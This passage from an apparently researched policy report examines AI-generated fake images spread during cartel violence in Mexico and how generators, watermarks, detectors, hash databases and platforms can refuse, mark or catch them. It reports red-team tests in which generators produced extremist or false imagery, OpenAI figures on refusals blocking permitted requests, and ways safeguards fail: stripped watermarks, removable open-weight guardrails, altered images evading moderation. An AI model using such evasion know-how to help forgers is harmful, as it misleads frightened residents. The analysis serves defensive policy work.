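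Olguín gave the clearest testimony about behaviour. She told the Associated Press that one post had warned that "after a certain hour they were going to kill everyone". She thought such posts were part of the reason people stayed off the streets, and that the false news had helped protect people even though it spread immense fear. Victoria Elizabeth Peceril, a 31-year-old mother of three in Guadalajara, said she had not known what was true and had been very frightened. The man near Puerto Vallarta who believed everything at first said the images resembled "what you see in movies".

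These are a few people whom reporters met or telephoned, and they had good reasons to stay indoors even without the fakes. The governor had declared a code red. The U.S. Embassy in Mexico's *Security Alert Update 3* (2026) told Americans to shelter in place and listed locations in at least 16 states, from Tijuana to Cancún. OPB's *Oregon residents, expats recount unrest following cartel violence in Mexico* (2026) describes an Oregon woman getting news by email about her 79-year-old mother, who was staying inside as instructed just north of Puerto Vallarta.

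People who stayed home because of a false report of a massacre still avoided a real risk. According to New Lines Magazine's *Mexico Convulses After the Death of Its Most Wanted Drug Lord* (2026), armed men in Jalisco forced a group of environmental activists out of their van, burned it with their phones and equipment inside, and used the wreck to block the road.

Prevue Meetings reported that by Monday morning Puerto Vallarta was calm but shuttered, with no public transport and very few cars. Empty streets help a cartel look as if it controls the city. But the interviews and official figures cannot show how many people the fakes kept indoors who would otherwise have gone out despite the smoke and the advice from the governor and the embassy.

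Travel recovered quickly. After two days of delays and cancellations, Guadalajara airport operated 96 per cent of its scheduled flights on 24 February and Puerto Vallarta 95 per cent, according to Travelpress' *Airports, tourism organizations provide updates following events in Jalisco* (2026). Passenger numbers for the whole of February were 5.3 per cent lower than a year earlier in Puerto Vallarta and 1.6 per cent lower in Guadalajara, according to the operator's figures in Banderas News' *GAP* (2026). If Puerto Vallarta's entire fall had come in the last seven days of the month, its traffic in those days would have been about a fifth below normal. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since Tijuana, more than a thousand kilometres away, lost 7.4 per cent.

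The evidence from hotels is less settled. Vallarta Today's *Puerto Vallarta Hotel Occupancy Recovered Within Weeks After February Dip* (2026) reports that occupancy in Puerto Vallarta and Guadalajara fell by about 30 per cent and was back to normal by the second week. Its source is the president of a tourism council, who has an interest in good news. IIEG (2026), Jalisco's statistics institute, found that the income of the state's hotels and restaurants in March was 11.88 per cent lower than a year earlier after inflation, even though Holy Week, which began in March in 2026 but in April in 2025, should have raised it. Guests may have come back at lower prices, or residents may have eaten out less. The figures don't separate the effect of fake pictures from that of burnt vehicles, government warnings and anything else that affected trade that spring.

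In December 2025, after a minor earthquake, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England. No armed group was involved. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Like the shopkeeper who pays a group that is probably weak, the managers did not need to believe the picture to act on it. A police commander who sees a picture of an ambush on the road ahead also has to decide whether to act before knowing if it is real.

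Fakes may also affect the people who correct them. Alberto Escorcia, the journalist who received threats in Mexico, posted his video during the chaos, according to Channels TV's *TikTok Disinformation* (2026). If threats persuade others to stay quiet, fakes survive longer and become more worthwhile to make, but one case isn't enough to tell how often threats have that effect.

### The case against alarm

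Sceptics can argue that generative AI adds little, because a forger can already mislead people for free by putting a new caption on old footage. At most a quarter of the false posts that the Tecnológico de Monterrey counted in Mexico involved AI, and other crises show a similar mixture. *The War of Screens* (Gutiérrez Cortés, 2026) monitored false material about the war involving Iran from 28 February to 6 March 2026, and found AI-generated scenes of bombings circulating beside old videos and footage from other countries. One clip, shared more than 1,700 times, supposedly showed an Iranian attack on an American base in Djibouti but actually showed an explosion in Port Sudan in May 2025.

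Generative AI helps forgers when no suitable recording exists. There was no old footage of Puerto Vallarta in flames with its church and coastline visible, so a forger who wanted that image had to make it.

Most fakes probably reach few people. Only 20 to 30 of the Mexican posts passed 100,000 views, and the American participants in Xue's experiment were reluctant to share what they saw, averaging 2.44 on a willingness scale from 1 to 7. But a group needs only one fake to succeed, and it can release it when many people are looking for news. Gutiérrez Cortés found that misleading material about Iran was most abundant in the first days, when people most wanted explanations.

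Some of the people who pay attention are already on the group's side. The mourners whom El Colegio de México found online after Oseguera's death did not admire him because of a fake image of a burning airliner, and a fan who enjoys a fake adds nothing to the cartel's strength. This is a good reason to discount the popularity of propaganda among supporters, as with the dancing jihadists on TikTok. The reason applies less in Guadalajara, where the people who hid indoors were mostly the cartel's potential victims rather than its admirers.

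The Mexican evidence favours the sceptics on lasting beliefs, because fear rose where the violence was and had fallen in most of those places by June. It doesn't refute the worry about the first few hours. INEGI's interviewers started only on Monday, after the government said it had cleared the roads, and they asked each household once. They could not have detected a panic that began at eleven on Sunday morning and ended by the evening, which can be long enough for a bluff to work.

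Bad fakes can also make a group look ridiculous. Viewers found the Islamic State's synthetic newsreader unconvincing, and jihadists mocked one another over AI. A cartel that released a video of soldiers with six fingers would invite the same mockery, and its rivals would spread the video. But viewers have to notice the flaws, and the best generators leave fewer of them. Ridicule also does little harm to a group that didn't release the fake. The Puerto Vallarta picture was among the most widely shared fakes of the day, even though some copies still had the Gemini logo in the corner.

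## What AI companies can refuse or detect at the generator

The picture of Puerto Vallarta in flames passed through Google's systems before it reached TikTok or X, so Google had a chance to refuse it. A company that runs a hosted generator can act at several stages, from setting the rules that users accept to reporting a user to the police. It learns something different at each stage, but it rarely sees the caption that makes a picture a false show of strength.

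### From the rules to the police

A usage policy sets rules before the company sees any request. Google forbids people to use its generative AI to promote "violent extremism or terrorism" or to mislead others, according to *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. OpenAI's policy for its video generator, Sora, named disinformation until a revision, due on 29 October 2025, replaced it with a ban on using the tools "to manipulate or deceive people". Both policies would cover a fake picture of a burning airport. But a ban on deception cannot stop a request unless the request reveals the deception, so it mainly serves to justify closing an account later.

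In ChatGPT, the chat model considers an image request first and can refuse it, according to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which describes the product's risks and safeguards. The model has access to the conversation, so a user who writes that the picture should frighten a rival gang gives it a reason to refuse. A second model then checks all text and images sent to the image generator, and the finished image before the user sees it. For Sora 2, OpenAI also checks video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene.

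Checking the output matters because generators add things that nobody asked for. ADL's testers asked Sora 2 for a cartoon of a child wearing a shirt that praised "764", a network that glorifies violence and exploits children. They did not request any sound, but Sora 2 made the child say that 764 was "the best number ever". Checking the prompt could not have caught that line, and the output check missed it too.

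Account monitoring lets a company consider a user's history as well as the current request. In the best-documented case, OpenAI closed the account of a lone attacker in Canada in June 2025 after its abuse detection systems identified it. The company did not tell the police because the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. Eight months later the attacker killed five children and a teacher in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to DW. OpenAI admitted in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, after the attacker's name became public, it discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. The Logic quotes the company as promising that it would report the first account under its new rules.

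The case shows that banning an account does not stop the person behind it. It also suggests that police referrals will seldom affect bluffs. OpenAI's new rules concern imminent and critical risks to safety, and a request for a picture of a fire does not threaten anyone in particular.

An account's history can also be misleading or unavailable to the provider. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that extremists share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so the requests on one account may come from several people. *How ISIS is Adopting AI Vol. 2* (Marzuk and Green, 2025) describes a pro-Islamic State outlet recommending an AI assistant whose provider cannot read its users' conversations and so has no history to monitor.

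Companies can also share what they know, since each may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI saw the prompts, another company may have made the videos, and the platforms saw the posts. GIFCT (2025), an industry forum for countering terrorism online, brought together 40 researchers, officials and company representatives to review cases of this kind of misuse. To stop a panic, however, a company would have to pass on a suspicious request within the hour, which is much harder than discussing old cases.

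### A flag and a fire

AI companies can easily refuse a request for a realistic picture of masked men under the Islamic State's flag because the request names the group. If the prompt filter misses it, they can still look for the flag in the finished picture.

A company that runs an image generator cannot easily tell whether a request for a picture of an airliner on fire at an airport is meant to deceive. Film-makers request such pictures to plan scenes, news sites to illustrate articles about runway safety, and airports to prepare emergency drills. A forger can type the same words and get the same picture, so neither the request nor the image is evidence of deception. The forger makes the false claim, that the fire is in Guadalajara and happening now, in a caption on another company's website.

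A chatbot can reject a false claim more easily than an image generator can. If someone asks a chatbot whether gunmen have seized an airport, it can answer that they have not, but a picture without a caption contains no claim that the company could check. This may help to explain the findings of a study by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, summarised in AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*. Major chatbots rejected false claims about elections, but the same companies' image generators produced fake evidence for those claims on request.

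Stricter refusals would mostly affect honest users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an earlier image generator with and without refusals by the chat model, with its other checks in place both times. Adding the refusals raised the rate at which the system avoided forbidden images from 96.9 to 97.5 per cent, but lowered the share of permitted requests it fulfilled from 89.9 to 83.0 per cent.

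If those rates applied to 10,000 requests, 100 of which broke the rules, the refusals would stop, on average, less than one more forbidden request and block about 680 more permitted ones. Ordinary users probably met far fewer refusals, because the prompts came from testers trying to find the system's mistakes. The trade-off could be worse for the burning airliner. OpenAI could label its test requests as forbidden or permitted, but nobody could label the airliner request from its wording alone.

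Asking users to state their purpose would not solve the problem, since a forger can claim to be a film-maker and the company has no quick way to check.

### What independent tests have measured

ADL gave the same 50 prompts to four video generators between August and October 2025. The prompts contained hateful stereotypes, slogans and references to mass shooters, some of them in coded language. Sora 2 refused the most prompts, 30, but still made videos for the other 20. Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused 2 and the original Sora refused none. Some of the videos only loosely matched the request, so these numbers overstate how much usable propaganda the generators made.

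Some makers of image generators have also let through the most recognisable material. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* examined about 20,000 images that xAI's chatbot Grok made in one week and found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among them.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found image generators relatively reliable in categories that the law regulates but unreliable when a prompt could mean several things. On one benchmark, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52 per cent of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40 per cent of the time. Both did badly on violence. Google's generator often altered the prompt to make the picture milder, while Seedream tended either to block the request or to produce something extreme.

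A picture without gore can still make a group look stronger than it is. The Puerto Vallarta image showed no blood or bodies, so a generator that removed gore from every request would not have changed it.

Counting refusals can therefore give a false impression of safety. In November 2026, Alice, the security company that published Marzuk and Green's article, announced that it had tested 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts. It reported that half of the outputs were unsafe and that high refusal rates hid some of the unsafe images. A generator that refuses 80 of 100 such prompts and makes 20 harmful pictures has a higher refusal rate than one that refuses 50 and makes 50 harmless ones. Alice sells protection against this kind of failure, so it has a commercial interest in finding it.

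The largest test devoted to terrorism covered only text. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that 27 models fully refused 57 per cent of almost 2,500 questions. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about getting firearms. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the same benchmark, concludes that developers seem to have built safeguards around the questions they expected. If they built image safeguards the same way, those safeguards would recognise a famous flag but miss an ordinary-looking fire.

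None of these tests measured how often generators will make a fake convoy, battle or burning airport. Journalists have come closest. In late 2025, The Verge's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* reported that Google's Gemini app made a picture of the White House on fire when asked. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked the same generator for images supporting 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and got all 30. They chose the claims because they were false, so in this test the prompts themselves could have given the generator a reason to refuse.

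### Narrower rules and their costs

A company could refuse to generate realistic images of destruction in a real, named place during an emergency there. Google might have recognised Puerto Vallarta, especially if the forger uploaded a Google Earth view of it, as the fact-checkers' comparison suggests. But false reports about the airport were circulating within about two hours of the governor's code red, so an official alert would have to trigger the rule automatically.

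Such a rule might still have missed the burning airliner, because the picture did not need to show anything unique to Guadalajara when the caption could name the city. The rule works best for pictures of recognisable places, and those may be the most convincing.

Newspapers would lose little because they want real photographs of a disaster, and cartoonists could keep working if the rule covered only realistic images. Researchers who make fakes to study how people react to them would have to wait, and so would emergency planners. A greater problem could be that a government able to switch the rule on by declaring an emergency could also use it to block realistic satire about its own failures.

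Refusing to generate the flags and logos of designated terrorist groups is simpler, and a company can look for them in both the prompt and the picture. This would make propaganda posters harder to produce, but the best-known fakes in Mexico did not depend on a cartel logo. It would also hinder film-makers reconstructing an attack, teachers and people who mock these groups. Governments disagree about which separatists are terrorists, so a company with users worldwide would have to choose whose list to follow.

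Companies already restrict pictures of real people, but unevenly. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, researchers at the Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Grok allowed every request, ChatGPT allowed about half and Sora was highly restricted. In a later test by the monitoring company NewsGuard, reported by SpaceDaily, Grok made fake photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of the five politicians requested, while Gemini declined to show him with Donald Trump.

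A rule against depicting real people could stop someone from faking new orders from a dead leader, provided the generator recognised the leader. It would probably recognise Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, but it would be much less likely to recognise a deputy commander in Cauca such as Marlon, whose survival was in dispute. The rule would not apply to Azzghim, the invented Tuareg fighter. It would also restrict satirists and journalists, since much political satire puts a real politician in an invented scene.

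### What companies have disclosed about violent groups

Australia's online safety regulator reported in March 2025 that Google had received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist content made with Gemini (Kaye, Reuters). For a few months, this appeared to be the first figure on terrorist content made with a commercial generator. Google did not disclose how many of the reports it had verified.

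eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) corrected this in July. Google had told the regulator that the 258 reports covered everything it reviewed under its rules on dangerous content, a broader category. They dated from April 2023 to February 2024, so they also predated the newer generators. The true number of reports about terrorist content could be anywhere from none to 258, and not all of those need have been accurate.

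OpenAI publishes reports on cases it investigates, but these largely concern scams, hacking and influence operations linked to states. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a Chinese influence operator and a fake dating agency run from Cambodia to scam young men in Indonesia. The scarcity of armed groups in these reports could mean that few use ChatGPT, that their accounts are hard to recognise, or that the company prefers not to publicise them.

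The reports also show how investigators connected users' requests with what appeared online. Investigators searched public websites and found activity that matched the tactics the Chinese operator had described to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another case, in which the company traced an AI-edited picture of a data centre to a post on X by an account that was probably fake. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to write their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

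Someone who uses a chatbot for office work gives investigators a lot to read, but a request for one picture of a burning city is hard to find among millions of others. The company could search for that request and connect it with a viral post, but usually only after the picture had spread, so this would help more with attribution than with prevention.

Some of the most specific evidence that a violent group uses commercial AI came from Boko Haram members in Nigeria. According to DW, they told Cambridge University researchers that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks, design explosive devices and repair weapons. Four competing companies make these chatbots, so no single company's records would show all of the group's use. The members also had reason to exaggerate, because claiming to have mastered the latest technology makes a group sound more dangerous.

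In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, found that terrorists were only beginning to experiment with generative AI. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The change shows that violent people have become used to the tools, but because these cases involve help with violence itself, they don't measure how often such people make pictures to seem stronger.

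### What open-weight models put out of reach

All of these controls depend on a company controlling access to the model, so they don't work when people run an open-weight model themselves. The developer also can't recall an open-weight model once it is released. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that Anthropic could withdraw access to its Fable 5 model when the US government judged it to be a security concern, but copies of an open-weight model would have stayed in use.

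| Control | Hosted generator | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company can close an account that breaks it | The licence may forbid misuse, but nobody sees it |
| The model's refusal | Works for most users | The user can remove it |
| Checks of input and output | The company runs them | The user can leave them out |
| Account history | The company can read it, unless it has promised not to | There is no account |
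| Reports to other firms or police | Possible | The developer has nothing to report |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible | Copies stay in circulation |

Open-weight models are not necessarily unsafe when their developers release them. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, the safer models were not consistently open or closed. But two open models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests. Those figures are for text. Open image generators may behave differently, but they would also have no company monitoring their use.

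The largest open-weight models need more computing power than people have at home. One example is Kimi K3, a Chinese language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. Many people therefore use such models through companies that run them on servers, and *Guardrails Under Test* argues that these companies should have safety obligations too. Such obligations would protect less against fake pictures, because much smaller image generators can run on a good home computer.

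Refusals by hosted generators can still matter, because people tend to use whatever is convenient. Whoever made the Puerto Vallarta picture could have installed an open-weight generator but used Google's instead. Determined users sometimes get round a hosted generator's safeguards, so in practice a refusal adds some time and trouble.

How much refusals deter a forger depends on what the forger hopes to gain. In the earlier example, faking was worthwhile for a weak group while the chance of exposure was below 0.6. If refusals doubled the cost of a fake from 1 to 2, that limit would fall only to 0.53. An anonymous user who wants attention might gain 1.5 from a successful fake and lose nothing if exposed. For that user, faking at a cost of 1 is worthwhile while the chance of exposure is below one third, but faking at a cost of 2 never is. With these invented numbers, refusals would discourage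 the anonymous user and barely affect the weak group.

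## Watermarks, detection software and platform moderation

A company can mark the fakes people make with its AI generator so that others can recognise them later. Google's software had marked the picture of Puerto Vallarta in flames, which helped fact-checkers trace it to a Google generator. The mark did not stop the picture from spreading, because such marks only help when somebody checks for them.

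### How a hidden watermark works

The best-documented watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes its two neural networks. After a generator has finished a picture, an encoder makes slight changes across it that people should not notice. A decoder can then score any picture, with a higher score when the hidden pattern seems to be there.

Google trains the encoder and decoder together. The training software marks some pictures and leaves others alone, then crops, compresses, rotates or filters them, and the decoder has to tell the marked ones from the rest. A limit on how much the encoder may alter a picture keeps the pattern invisible, though a stronger pattern would survive more damage.

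To turn a score into an answer, the software compares it with the scores of pictures that have no watermark. If n is the number of those pictures and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new picture, the software calculates

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Suppose n is 9,999 and k is 4. Then p is 0.0005, so the score would be very unusual for an unmarked picture. If the software reports a watermark only when p is 0.001 or less, it should wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in 1,000. It also compares the score with those of marked pictures, and can give no answer when the evidence is unclear.

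The pattern can also carry a short message. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits (ones and zeros) into a 512-by-512-pixel picture. Such a message can distinguish between models, customers or users, so it could in principle help investigators identify who made a fake.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs after 30 kinds of everyday change, such as cropping and compression. With the false alarm rate set at 0.1 per cent, it found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks, while the best rival system found 90.62 per cent. SynthID-O still found 99.72 per cent when each change was as severe as the test range allowed. Google was testing its own product, and the tests measure accidental damage. The researchers consider perfect security against deliberate attacks impossible and try to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

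A watermark shows that an AI tool produced or altered a picture, but it does not prove that the event was invented. Sharpening a real photograph with Google's AI also adds a watermark. The AI-enhanced picture of the Learjet crash in Florida, for example, showed a real crash.

An attacker might also add a forged watermark to a genuine photograph. A government could then use such a watermark as apparent proof that real pictures of a town it had lost were fake. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could store a digital fingerprint of each picture its generator makes, and trust a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. But false matches become more common as the collection grows, so the company would have to delete old fingerprints after a time, and could then no longer use them to check old pictures.

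### Signed content credentials

Unlike watermarks, content credentials accompany a picture without altering it. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A generator or camera attaches a cryptographically signed record of where the file came from and how it was edited. Anyone can check the signature to see who issued the record and whether it has changed since.

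A credential can hold much more information than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. Uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can remove or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI therefore began adding SynthID watermarks to its images alongside credentials in May 2026, and extended the watermarks to audio in July.

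Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard to certify real material, according to OpenAI. This could help identify recycled footage, since a signed history may show that a "new" video is years old. It would not expose a staged convoy, because the recording would be genuine. Armed groups also have good reason to avoid cameras that sign their recordings, so a video without a credential may still be authentic, like most footage from a war.

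### Where the marks fail

Watermark detection works only on images from generators that add a watermark. Google's SynthID adds its watermark after the image is generated, so Google can use it with any model. For the same reason, someone running an open-weight generator at home can skip that step.

Checkers can also miss watermarks that have been damaged. EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, found that Google's checker failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026, in which Meta's new checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

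People also have to know which checker to use. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that anyone can upload an image and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and the detector from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, covers only ByteDance products. A resident who receives a picture of a burning airport might have to try four websites, and would still learn nothing if the generator left no mark. OpenAI's checker rightly treats a missing signal as inconclusive.

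California and the European Union introduced rules on 2 August 2026 that require many AI companies to offer detection tools. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked at 13 companies that month for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* and found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

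### Labels that do not appear

Platforms could check every upload and label AI-generated content so that users don't have to identify it themselves. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33 per cent). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

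| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

*AI disclosure on social media*, by the news-industry standards body IPTC, reports that every platform except Instagram had improved its labelling of AI-generated files since October. Whether a file got a label depended on which tool made it, which device uploaded it and where. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Some images from Meta's AI that Instagram recognised got no label on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta had recorded their AI origin in a different metadata field from the one that C2PA uses.

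These conditions were favourable because the material came from large companies that had promised to make it recognisable as AI-generated. A forger can choose a generator whose developer has made no such promise.

When a platform labels only some AI-generated pictures, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels 33 of them. Of the 967 pictures without a label, 67 are AI-generated, so a missing label should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. A viewer who assumes that the platform labels every AI-generated picture would take a missing label as proof that the picture is real, and the forger would be better off than if there were no labels.

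### Detection software and the problem of rare fakes

Detection software can examine a picture that carries no watermark. Developers train it on real and AI-generated material to recognise statistical traces that generators tend to leave. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, for example, scores each frame of a video and then the whole clip. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with a demonstration version in 2026. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and note that the detectors do not usually identify which generator made a picture.

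A detector's errors matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real posts. It flags 90 fakes and 495 real posts (5 per cent of 9,900). Only 15 per cent of the 585 flagged posts are fake, even though the detector classifies nearly 95 per cent of all posts correctly.

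The same detector does much better when fakes are common.

| Fakes among 10,000 posts | Fakes flagged | Real posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged in the first case, it would remove more than five real posts for every fake. It could instead use the detector to choose which posts moderators review first. They would review 585 posts instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 fakes. The 9,415 posts that the detector passed would contain only ten fakes, about one in 940.

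A fact-checker's situation is closer to the last row of the table. Someone who already suspects a picture because of garbled writing or impossible windows might give it an even chance of being fake, and a detector's warning would then raise the probability to 95 per cent. Mesa used Hive's score for the burning airliner in this way, together with visible flaws and official statements.

Watermark checks suffer less from this problem because they raise far fewer false alarms. Suppose that half of the 100 fakes carry a watermark and that the check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of real posts. It would flag about 50 fakes and ten real posts, so more than 80 per cent of its warnings would be correct. But it would miss all the fakes without a watermark, which is the kind a careful forger would make.

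The detection rates in these examples are invented. A published rate may not hold in a crisis, because footage from a gun battle is often shaky, dark and compressed by several apps before anyone checks it. Different detectors can also produce very different results for the same video, as they did for the Pakistani soldier's video.

### Hash matching and the shared database

Platforms have a more dependable method, called hash matching, for finding copies of material that somebody has already identified. It compares short digital fingerprints, or hashes. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to a grid of 16 by 16 squares, turns it grey, and records a 1 for each square lighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, producing a string of 256 digits. Saving the picture again in lower quality changes few of these digits, so the software might treat two pictures as copies if no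 more than 30 differ.

The method relies on people to decide what belongs on the list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has built such a list for images of child sexual abuse since 2015. Human assessors view every item, according to its *All-time hash data*. Companies that use the list can then block new uploads of the same material. Child abuse imagery is illegal in any context, but a terrorist video may appear lawfully in a news report, and matching fingerprints cannot distinguish lawful uses from unlawful ones.

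The industry forum GIFCT runs a database of this kind for terrorist content. A member company that finds a video adds the video's fingerprint without sharing the video. Other members can search their own services for copies, and each decides under its own rules what to do with them. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), seven companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic.

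The database works well for official propaganda, which supporters copy thousands of times. It is weak against generated variants, because each new picture of the same burning city has a different fingerprint. If a forger posts twenty versions, somebody has to identify each one before the platforms can find its copies. Allowing more digits to differ between matching fingerprints would catch more variants but also produce more false matches. False matches also become more likely as the database grows. If one comparison in a billion is a false match, checking an upload against a million stored fingerprints will wrongly flag about one upload in 1,000.

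Supporters also adapt to what each platform removes. *AI Caliphate* (Criezis, 2024) found that people had altered about 22 per cent of its 286 pro-Islamic State images to avoid moderation. The most prolific creator posted altered versions on Instagram and Facebook and kept unaltered ones on Pinterest and the art site Pixiv. Fingerprinting an image on one service does little to stop it spreading on another that does not check for that fingerprint.

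Platforms could use the same technique against recycled footage. When the BLA's 2022 recording of a train bombing reappeared in March 2025 as the Jaffar Express hijacking, a match with the older copy could have shown that it was three years old. The database would need to record when each video first appeared and cover ordinary news footage as well as terrorist content. A database of propaganda alone is unlikely to have included the footage of a burnt street in Nepal that people presented as Mexico.

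### Slowing a fake and coordinating in a crisis

A platform that is unsure about a post can stop recommending it until somebody has checked it. If a post starts with 10 shares and the number doubles every 15 minutes, it has 2,560 after two hours. If the platform slows the doubling to every 30 minutes, it has 160. In the earlier model of bluffing, slowing the spread reduces what a group gains before exposure, which detection a day later cannot do.

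Slowing posts also delays true warnings. On the morning of El Mencho's death, a platform that slowed every post about fires in Guadalajara would have delayed useful news of blocked roads along with the false reports of a burning airliner. Slowing only dramatic claims from accounts with no local history would do less harm, but it would still delay a post from a tourist who really had filmed an attack.

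Companies use GIFCT's Incident Response Framework to share information when real-world violence spreads online. GIFCT revised the framework in 2025 and activated it 14 times that year. The framework responds to terrorist and violent extremist violence, so a completely invented attack may not trigger it. It could be more useful when fakes accompany real violence, provided that members share warnings about false claims as well as copies of the attackers' videos. Whether it would cover a cartel depends on where companies draw the line between terrorism and organised crime.

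### Bans, and what 28 million removals leave out

Most large platforms ban violent groups by name, including their official accounts and praise for them. These bans work best against a group's official media arm, which needs a recognisable channel for people to trust its claims. They work less well against an anonymous account that posts an image of a burning airport with no flag or slogan. A platform can remove that image only under a misinformation rule, and must first establish that the claim is false.

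Removal totals are a poor measure of how well platforms stop violent groups' propaganda, and TikTok's figures for Pakistan are an example. Baloch notes that the company prohibits violent individuals and the glorification of violence. By its own count, TikTok took down 28,198,284 videos that people in Pakistan had posted in the third quarter of 2025, 99.8 per cent of them before anyone reported them and 95.9 per cent within 24 hours. Four months later, videos of the BLA's leader and its women fighters went viral on TikTok.

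The total covers every kind of rule-breaking, so it does not show how many of the videos promoted an armed group. It also covers only users based in Pakistan, so it leaves out supporters elsewhere who post about Balochistan.

TikTok's proactive rate of 99.8 per cent is a share of the videos it removed, not of all the videos that broke its rules. If TikTok found 998 videos itself and users reported two more, the rate would be 99.8 per cent whether it had missed ten videos or ten thousand. A platform that received no user reports would score close to 100 per cent. To estimate how much it misses, TikTok would have to review a random sample of the videos still on the platform and publish the result.

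Removal speed can mislead in the same way. On these figures, about 1.16 million videos stayed up for more than 24 hours, long enough for a video to attract most of its viewers. The total does not show how many people watched the videos before they were removed or how many videos TikTok removed by mistake, so it cannot show whether moderation reduced the BLA's apparent strength or silenced people who were only discussing it.

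### Private messages

Platforms can do much less once a picture moves into a private chat. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, only the people in the chat can read the messages, so the company cannot compare a picture with a database or run a detector on it. It can still limit how many chats a user may forward a message to at once, as WhatsApp does, and act when somebody in the chat reports a message.

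Companies can, however, see public channels on the same apps, such as the WhatsApp channel that mentioned the BLA's Operation Herof a week in advance. Telegram also has large public channels, and the German federal police say it obeys removal orders, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*.

In a private chat, it is up to the recipient to check a picture. Sending the picture has probably removed its credential, but the watermark may have survived. The student in Guadalajara whose friends sent her frightening images could therefore have tested them in Gemini. This would have worked only if the images came from generators that Google's checker covers, and if she had known about the tool and had a few calm minutes to use it.

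### EU and UK duties in December 2026

Three sets of rules matter most in Europe, and none of them deals squarely with false claims of strength.

Since 2022, the EU's regulation on terrorist content online has let a national authority order a platform to remove terrorist content, or block access to it, throughout the EU within one hour. The regulation applies to companies outside the EU that offer services there, but only to content they make available to the public. Its definition of terrorist content covers material that incites people to commit terrorist offences, including by glorifying them, and material that threatens such offences. The regulation exempts content published for education, journalism, art, research or counterterrorism.

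A BLA video threatening an attack could fall under this definition. A fake picture of a burning airliner with a neutral caption probably would not, because it reports an attack without praising or threatening one.

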